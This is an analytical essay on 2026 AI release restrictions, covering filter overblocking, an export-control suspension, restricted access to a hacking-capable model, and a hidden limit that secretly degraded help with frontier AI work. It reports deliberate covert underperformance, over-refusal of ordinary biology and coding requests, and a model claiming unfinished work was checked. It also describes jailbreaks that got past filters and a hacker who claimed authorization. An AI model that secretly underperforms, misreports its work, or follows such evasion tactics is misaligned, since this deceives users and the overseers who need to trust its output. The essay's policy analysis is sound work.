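Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that it can be confident of catching dangerous ones. It calls this overblocking a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also means that someone who narrowly gets past the filter should reach only material that is probably safe.

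Users complained that the filters were too broad. In 2025, a reader of Stein-Perlman's post had already described a similar mistake, in which Claude stopped in the middle of a sentence about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because the setting included genetically engineered people. Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this was a drawback for customers.

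### The order of June 12

Soon after the release, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw.

In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but cited laws on exporting civilian technology that has intelligence uses.

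The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time government intervention led a company to suspend general access to a model.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company distinguished a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, from a narrow one, which works only in specific circumstances. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the launch. It believed every developer's safeguards had narrow jailbreaks.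 It argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every developer. The company also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic then tested the Amazon findings on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

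On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business reported that Lutnick attributed the decision to a review of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone the authorities have not approved.

According to DW, Lutnick wrote that the government had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Anthropic published its own list of commitments:

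- give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards;
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it would not answer basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code. Anthropic promised to improve the filters over the following weeks.

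### What standard a filter must meet

The government had better reasons for concern than Lutnick gave in his letter. By Anthropic's own account, the model behind the filter was exceptionally good at hacking, and hundreds of millions of people could use it. Outsiders had evaded part of the filter almost at once. Anthropic showed that the flaws they found were easy ones, but that doesn't prove the same technique could never find a hard one. A needless suspension would cost Anthropic some weeks of business, while a successful attack on a power grid or a bank might be impossible to undo.

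Anthropic's distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks also matters less for hacking than for biology. Someone making a biological weapon would need dozens of correct answers, so a jailbreak that yields one or two is of little use, but a hacker might need only one previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic came close to conceding this in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which allows a higher rating for a single severe finding even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.

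The order was still a clumsy remedy because it sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to follow it exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's foreign safety researchers would have lost access. Government testers had also worked on the safeguards before launch, so the main thing missing was an agreed way to decide how serious a new jailbreak was. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, whose publisher was founded by a member of Amazon's board, questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all and argues that any intervention should at least follow a predictable process.

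Anthropic's draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, is an attempt at such a method. It scores a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can learn it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever its other features. For example, if a jailbroken model had discovered Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, before people found it in 2021, that would have been serious. Finding it today would score 0, because every security scanner already detects it.

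This is the marginal risk that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring, and it is the right starting point, since blocking what anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. The Amazon findings would score 0 by Anthropic's account of them. But if one careless company released a powerful hacking model without safeguards, failures in every other company's filters would look less serious. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model also has an interest in low scores.

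A better standard than perfection or "significant obstacles" would measure what a determined attacker with realistic time and money could get through the filter that existing tools don't already provide. No known filter is perfect, so requiring perfection would make releasing nothing the only safe choice. "Significant obstacles" is too vague, because a developer can decide for itself when an obstacle is significant. The better standard would be stricter where a single answer could do great harm, and people who don't work for the developer would do the testing. The developer and the government would agree in advance on which test results would lead to a model's suspension, so that neither had to decide in a hurry.

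Such a standard must also count the harmless requests that the filter blocks. The classifier that satisfied the government made Fable 5 worse at ordinary programming to stop something that much weaker models could do, according to Anthropic's tests. Defenders protect their systems by finding and fixing flaws, so an overly strict filter on hacking can reduce security.

### Finding on tests 1, 4 and 6

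The filters against biological weapons clearly pass the first test, that the harm could be catastrophic, and the distillation filter does not. The hacking filters probably pass, because an attack on a power grid or a banking system could cause vast damage, although most of the requests they block could not lead to harm on that scale.

The classifiers do well on the fourth test, which concerns measured ability and claims that could turn out to be false. Anthropic published refusal rates, testers' successes and a forecast of how often public jailbreaks would be available. The evidence about the models' abilities is less firm. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out a danger it had not measured.

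The filters partly pass the sixth test, which is whether outsiders can check a measure. Bounty hunters, government institutes and Amazon's researchers tested them, and some found flaws. But the public cannot see the detailed threat models and has to rely largely on Anthropic's word about how secure the weights are.

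## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Fable 5's filters let anyone use a powerful model while blocking some requests. Two months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic had no filters that it trusted to block hacking requests, so it relied on access control. It announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to organizations it had chosen.

The best-known precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI warned that people might use it to produce disinformation and spam, and at first published only a small version. It published three larger versions over the next nine months, and said on releasing the largest that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A staged release can only delay access, because a developer cannot take back weights it has published. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a more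 durable arrangement in which the developer keeps control of the weights and people use the model remotely, usually over the internet. The developer can then change who may use it. Most companies that sell chatbots work this way but accept almost any customer, whereas almost nobody could buy Mythos Preview.

### What Anthropic and others measured

To attack software, a hacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested Anthropic's model on both skills. For exploits, they used flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had since fixed. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers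 also ran both models on about 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and graded the crashes from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 got past level 2 only once, and Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of the program, on ten targets.

To look for unknown flaws, the researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and essentially told the model to find a security problem. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then checked whether the finding was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits overnight and had working ones by morning.

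The model's hacking ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning; Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. A developer would therefore struggle to remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software.

The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. Taking over the institute's simulated company network requires 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human, and Mythos Preview did it in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version later succeeded in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore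 concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 public benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners had also begun spending far more on the search. In curl, a data-transfer tool that several AI scanners had probably already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

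The uncertainty about finding flaws matters less than it might seem. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, gives exploit writing as one of the main reasons for the limited release, and the outside evidence is strongest for that skill.

### Who got access, and at what price

Anthropic called its program Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security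 groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Access widened in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the restricted model | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview: about 50 organizations | Weaker models |
| June 2 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Weaker models |
| June 9 | Mythos 5: vetted security and biology users | Fable 5, the same model with filters |
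| October 6 | Mythos 5.1: security professionals, who apply for one of three tiers | Filtered models |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2: security and biomedical organizations that apply | Fable 5.2, the same model with filters |

The arrangement lasted through version 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026), except for the weeks in June when the export-control order interrupted it.

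The step from the second row to the third was abrupt. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later. Testers had already spent thousands of hours on the new safeguards, so the safeguards were presumably almost ready. Still, nobody outside the company could have predicted the release from what Anthropic had published about its standard.

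### What the partners repaired

Anthropic expected other developers to catch up soon and wanted software makers to use the time before then. Partners were to scan their own code, test their systems by attacking them, and fix what they found. Anthropic did much of the scanning of open-source software itself. Outside security firms reproduced many of the flaws and wrote reports for the maintainers. The maintainers then had to design and publish a fix, or patch, which protects users only after they install it.

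Some partners fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. By May 22 the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic described as high-severity or critical, though its progress report did not include a total for flaws fixed.

Open-source repairs went much more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it on November 2:

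| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. By November, Anthropic also had a list of 37,966 possible flaws, most of which no outside firm had reviewed.

The model finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The count also misses some fixes that maintainers published without announcing them.

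Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found further problems about five months into the project. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws and so has some commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check these figures against the ledger.

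The low repair rate means that delay alone was not enough. Anthropic would have needed to pay for more repair work, and it acknowledged in June that it should shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. The low rate does not make the project a failure, though, because fixing one flaw in software that billions of devices use can matter more than fixing a hundred obscure ones.

### How much time a restriction buys

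Withholding one model protects people only until someone else offers the same ability. Open-weight models matter most here because anyone can download the weights, and their makers cannot ban a user or fix a filter afterward.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by six to seven months. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag for earlier models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

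If an open-weight model takes six or seven months to match a closed one, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview was due between early October and early November. Anthropic thought something close to it had come sooner. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai had delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to do safety work. Simple tricks still got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a reason to stress the dangers of an open one, but its date roughly agrees with the estimate. On either date, defenders have a head start of about half a year.

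By early November, the head start had run out by either estimate, but seven out of eight reported open-source flaws still had no known patch.

Patches can help attackers, because a published fix shows them where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to get fixes onto people's computers quickly as well as write them.

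In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on defense. Uren describes a hacker of doubtful skill who used two older American models to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models the work was authorized, and the models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions.

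Uren is right that no restriction on hacking ability will last, but a delay of half a year is useful if defenders use it, and Firefox's users did benefit. The hacker's success is also stronger evidence against relying on filters than against controlling access, because a developer that has checked a customer's identity and employer can judge a request by more than its wording.

### OpenAI's version

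Anthropic at first gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to organizations it chose. OpenAI let the public use its main models with filters, and its trusted access program for cybersecurity loosened those filters for people who passed checks of their identities and security keys. OpenAI also tightens the filters for some users. It said that its new model, Astra, would refuse more requests from accounts the company considered higher-risk. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

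The two approaches have since converged. TechSpot reports that OpenAI gave a specialized hacking model to a small group of partners. Anthropic now sells filtered models to the public and takes applications for access to the rest.

OpenAI's approach relies more on its filters as its models improve. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

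The UK's AI Security Institute supplied outside evidence on December 1. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new simulated company network. Unlike the one from April, this network had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50 in computing.

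The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore good evidence of what the model can do, but not of what OpenAI's filters would let the public do with it. Within eight months of Anthropic withholding its model in April, OpenAI was offering the public, behind filters, one that seems much more capable.

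### Other reasons to restrict a model

Anthropic might have limited access for a reason unrelated to safety, such as lacking the computing power to serve everyone. Mythos Preview was probably expensive to run, since its price was about five times that of Anthropic's public models. But a company that limits access only because it is short of chips doesn't need to ask what its customers do. It can cap usage or raise the price until demand falls, and open the model to everyone once a cheaper version exists.

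Anthropic opened the model up as Fable 5 when it became cheaper. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. But Mythos 5 had the same price and the same underlying model, and Anthropic still reserved it for vetted users. A shortage of chips can't explain that difference in access, though it may have contributed to the original decision in April. Anthropic's internal records of spare capacity would show how much.

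Anthropic may also have restricted the release for publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the announcement with GPT-2's and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to judge it. Anthropic was also preparing for a possible stock market listing.

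Outside testers found the model unusually good at writing exploits, which suggests that the danger was not invented, although Schneier and the maintainers of curl raised reasonable doubts about its ability to find flaws. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release builds excitement, but thought the caution was justified. He looked up the OpenBSD repair and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

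Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of many of the findings it was keeping secret, so that anyone can later check that it had not made them up or altered them. A company that only wanted attention would have little reason to do this. None of this rules out publicity as an additional motive, since a true warning can be good advertising. A restriction that Anthropic kept after the attention had faded would be better evidence, and the continued vetting for Mythos 5.2 is some evidence of this kind.

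The third possibility is that Anthropic was selling early access to large firms. Most of the launch partners are huge companies, and several run the cloud services through which Anthropic sells its models. Free credits are also a standard way to win customers who will pay later. To distinguish this from a safety motive, one would check whether Anthropic chose partners for their budgets or for the damage an attack on their software could do, and whether any of them paid to keep competitors out.

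The known facts don't clearly show whether Anthropic chose partners by how many people depend on their software or by how much they could pay. Anthropic admitted Google, a direct competitor, and the Linux Foundation, which is not a rich customer. The June expansion added suppliers of power, water and health care, and for most partners Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But software that so many people depend on tends to belong to rich companies, so either criterion would have produced a similar list. The contracts would be better evidence than the list of partners.

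### Who is left out

Critics object that such a program gives more power to organizations that already have plenty. Amazon and Microsoft could search their own products for flaws with the best tool available, while small competitors had to wait. Johnston (2026), of the firm Liverton Security, raises concerns about who gets access and about the extra work for open-source teams. If independent researchers cannot use the model, they cannot check what Anthropic claims about it, so the company ends up choosing its own examiners. Anthropic also gains power by holding a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, which would be valuable to a spy agency.

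Anthropic replies partly that the benefits extend beyond Glasswing's partners. A small business that has never heard of the project is safer if the partners fix its browser and operating system. Anthropic also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and it has since opened applications to individual security professionals. It suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

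The reply works fairly well for ordinary users and less well for researchers. Letting a few dozen independent specialists test Mythos Preview in April would have added little risk, since Anthropic was already trusting staff at about 50 organizations with it. An outside body could have chosen the specialists, which would have answered part of Schneier's complaint about trust. The list of flaws is a harder problem, because publishing it would help attackers and giving it to maintainers all at once would overwhelm them. The best remedy is to pay for more people to check and fix the flaws.

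### Finding on tests 4 and 7

The restriction passes the fourth test, which requires measured ability and falsifiable claims. Anthropic published results that the UK institute and Epoch AI could compare with their own, and both organizations largely confirmed the claim about exploits. Anthropic's claims about how many serious flaws the model had found were less well supported, which Garrity could show only because the company had published a ledger. Anthropic also predicted that competitors would catch up within six to 12 months, and the first close match arrived in less than four.

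The seventh test is whether business motives alone would have produced the measure. They probably would not have, though this conclusion is far from certain. A company interested only in profit might well have offered an expensive model to large firms first and publicized the restriction dramatically. It would have had less reason to keep vetting users of Mythos 5 once the same model was on general sale at the same price. However, the vetting could still be explained by fear of lawsuits after a major hack, which is also a business motive.

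## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work

Anthropic may have had business reasons for vetting Mythos customers, but it presented the vetting as a safety measure. It gave both safety and commercial reasons for another restriction, which it introduced with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It made the model less helpful to people building advanced AI without telling them when the limits applied. Within two days, it stopped hiding the limits but kept them in place.

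### What Anthropic disclosed, and where

Anthropic described the limit in section 1.5 of Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and safeguards. The limit applied to requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were the software for a model's first main stage of training, the systems that spread training across many chips, and the design of those chips.

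Anthropic has since replaced the original text, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes much of it. Unlike Fable 5's visible filters, this limit let the model itself answer, but less effectively, and the change would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic said it could alter the instructions the model received, retrain a small number of its weights, or use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in a chosen direction. It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one organization in a thousand.

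The safety reason for the limits was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers, whose models could be as risky as Anthropic's "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

The commercial reason was that Anthropic already prohibited such work. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products, including "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Anthropic also bars business customers from training competing models. The limit on Fable 5 was much narrower than the consumer clause, which, read literally, might cover a student who trains a small program to sort photographs.

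Anthropic connected the two reasons by arguing that enforcement would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". A written ban slows only the companies that obey it. But breaking a broad rule against competition is poor evidence that a developer would be careless with a dangerous model.

Anthropic left the limit out of its launch post. The post listed only the subjects of the visible filters and promised to tell users whenever the system rerouted a request. The post was accurate, but someone who read only it would have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden limits.

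### The reaction and the reversal

Researchers found the paragraph within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported complaints from people who usually disagree about AI, including safety experts who tend to side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried to do the same.

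Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer would get worse help. Medical research was outside the limit's stated scope, but a cancer researcher who trained models could not check whether Anthropic's system had stayed within that scope.

Anthropic apologized on June 10. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company revised its *System Card* (2026) the next day. According to the revised version, the chatbot now sends flagged requests about frontier AI development to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have chosen the automatic fallback.

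Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* notes that Anthropic made the restriction visible but did not withdraw it. The company warned that the change might cause more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. One user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 after asking Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

Anthropic's brief descriptions of later models do not show whether they have the same limit. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, mentions safeguards in "high-risk, dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity". The June summary used almost the same phrase when the limit on AI development certainly existed, so the phrase does not show whether Fable 5.1 or its successor, Fable 5.2, kept the limit.

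### The case for a limit, and for hiding it

Several companies' frontier safety frameworks cover the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic explained that very fast research could upset the balance of power between nations even if people stayed in control, and could lead to catastrophe if the AI systems doing the research had dangerous goals of their own. It judged the current risks to be low, but called the effects of acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to that judgment.

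There was little evidence that Fable 5 itself was dangerous in this way. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, which Anthropic measures against a sustained doubling of its own pace. Anthropic found that Fable 5 met neither condition. It examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version and found, for example, 16 in which the model reported work as finished or checked when it was not. METR tested the model on 38 difficult software tasks and thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

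However, a model can help a rival long before it can replace the rival's staff. Anthropic reported that AI was already meaningfully speeding up its own work, more in engineering than in research judgment, and the limit was aimed at the same kind of engineering. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's finding of very low risk, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. The review concerned an earlier model, but a company that cannot show a risk is low has some reason to be cautious about spreading it.

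Anthropic's system card contains a second safety argument, which critics mostly overlooked. If Claude turned out to be misaligned, it could do great damage by undermining research at another leading AI developer. Anthropic counts the limit as a moderate protection against this, because it gives such developers less reason to use Fable 5 for important work. But the original limit made the model quietly do poor research for these developers, which is the kind of harm it was supposed to protect them from.

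The best argument for keeping a limit secret is that secrecy makes it harder to get around. Many automated jailbreaks work by trial and error, and an attacker who sees a message that the filter has caught a request knows to try something else. Britain's AI Security Institute has published a successful attack on Anthropic's classifiers that uses this feedback.

Suppose a hidden limit cuts a model's success rate on a programming task from 60% to 50%, and an attacker wants to know whether a new way of disguising a request avoids it. By the usual statistical standards, the attacker would need nearly 400 attempts with the disguise and nearly 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One attempt is usually enough to test a disguise against a visible filter.

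The same arithmetic applies to innocent users. A large company can afford 800 attempts at a task, while a graduate student probably cannot. So the secrecy would have worked best against people with little money, who were the least likely to be building a dangerous frontier model.

### What the secrecy would have cost

Anthropic relies partly on complaints to find filters that are too strict, but users could not have reported mistakes they did not know about. A hidden filter could therefore have grown broader without anyone outside the company noticing.

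The 0.03% figure also understates the harm. Safety researchers train models, alter them and study their internal workings, often with the same software that frontier developers use. Several said they could not tell whether the limit covered their work and so hesitated to use Fable 5. If researchers cannot tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, they have less reason to trust any answer near the limit's boundary, including those Anthropic did not weaken. A researcher could also abandon a good idea because an experiment failed when the model's code was deliberately weakened.

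In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". The weakened Fable 5 was not misaligned by Christiano's definition, because it was doing what its designer wanted. But customers were still paying for a tool that secretly worked against their purposes. Safety researchers have long worried about models that pretend to do their best, and in this case the developer was building that behavior into the model.

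According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the technique caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. The company said the released version did not increase the signs of distress it had seen in the prototypes, but this does not show that the limit affected only the intended requests.

Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. In 2025, Anthropic had described a partial precedent, in which it steered answers to suspected spammers. Steering a model away from writing spam prevents harmful output, whereas the limit on Fable 5 gave people worse help with work that could be legitimate.

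### Lambert's argument from consistency

Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict hacking and biology, and found its visible filters annoying but consistent. Lambert asked why the company had not treated AI development the same way: "why isn't there a classifier to downgrade AI research requests?" Lambert argued that if safety procedures were non-negotiable for Anthropic's leaders, they would not have released the model with such an unclear safeguard in one of their main areas of concern. Lambert concluded that Anthropic had mixed reasonable safety policies with an attempt to protect its market position.

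The four restrictions compare as follows:

| Subject | In the launch post | Treatment of flagged requests at launch | Vetted access announced in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Visible move to Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Visible move to Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Distillation | Yes | Visible move to Opus 4.8 | No |
| Frontier AI development | No | Hidden weakening of Fable 5 | No |

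Anthropic could reply that hidden limits are harder to evade, but that would also be a reason to hide the hacking filter, since criminals have more to gain from a jailbreak and the harm is more immediate. With a hidden filter, the model could have responded to a hacker looking for flaws in a bank's software by running a deliberately weak search and reporting that it found none.

A better reply, which Anthropic did not make in section 1.5, is that a secretly weakened answer is more dangerous in security work than in AI development. If the filter wrongly flagged a hospital's own engineer, the engineer might believe the false reassurance and leave the hospital exposed. A poor answer about training software usually wastes only time and money. This could justify treating the subjects differently, except that some of the wasted time would belong to people trying to make AI safer.

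Helping a rival also causes harm gradually. Unlike an attack on software, building a frontier model takes thousands of answers, so making each one slightly worse might be enough. This explains why Anthropic would weaken answers instead of blocking them, but not why it would do so secretly, because sending requests to Opus 4.8 also weakens the answers.

Anthropic's warning about false positives is some evidence that it had a technical reason for hiding the limits. A visible filter is easier to probe, so it may have to cover more requests to be equally effective. The hidden version may therefore have let Anthropic interfere with fewer people, while deceiving those it did interfere with. That would fit the spokesperson's description of the decision as a tradeoff.

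The distillation filter is the strongest evidence against Lambert's conclusion. It protects Anthropic's revenue more directly than the other restrictions do, yet Anthropic listed it in the launch post and told users when they triggered it. So the company did not simply hide its commercial restrictions and publicize its safety ones.

None of these replies explains why the launch post omitted the limit. Anthropic had already disclosed the limit in the system card, where any competitor could read about it, so leaving it out of the post did not make it harder to evade. The company may have expected a bad reaction. But a company determined to hide a commercial scheme would be unlikely to describe it in a public document, unless it feared that an employee would reveal it later.

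Lambert's argument therefore shows that the secrecy needed a special justification, which Anthropic never gave, but not that the motive was commercial. In a June 11 update, Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

### What would separate the motives

Anthropic planned to give vetted biologists and security specialists access to what its filters blocked. Neither the launch post nor the revised section 1.5 offered a similar exemption from the limit on AI development work to safety researchers, or to developers who could show that their safeguards were as good as Anthropic's. The limit depended on the subject of a request, so it would have slowed a developer with excellent safeguards as much as a reckless one. That fits the rule against competition better than it fits the stated danger.

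If the speed of AI development is itself the danger, a limit that applies only to customers leaves out one of the fastest developers, Anthropic itself. Anthropic used the model extensively in its research before releasing it. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had a more powerful model it did not intend to release, and that it was not slowing its development broadly. Progress at one leading company puts pressure on the others to hurry, even if that company's own progress is less dangerous because it has better safeguards than most, as Anthropic could argue.

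The limits' narrow scope is evidence that Anthropic was motivated by safety rather than competition. Its terms would have allowed it to hamper much ordinary AI work, including cheap products that compete with Claude for some customers, but it targeted only frontier development, where the safety argument is strongest. However, frontier developers are also the competitors Anthropic has most reason to fear, which weakens this evidence.

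An outside reviewer could learn more from a sample of the requests the system flagged. The safety explanation would seem more plausible if most came from large developers with weak safeguards, and less plausible if they came mainly from universities or careful rivals. A reviewer could also ask whether Anthropic had considered exemptions and why it rejected them. METR's test of the model's research ability did not address these questions.

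Even full access to the company's records might not give a clear answer, because Anthropic thinks its commercial success is good for safety. In the February report, Anthropic argued that staying at the frontier lets it develop practical safeguards, inform governments and influence other companies. An executive who believes this can sincerely see slowing a competitor as a safety measure. Critics such as Howard believe concentrating AI research in a few companies is itself dangerous, so they would object to the limit even if they were sure Anthropic meant well.

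### Finding on tests 5 and 7

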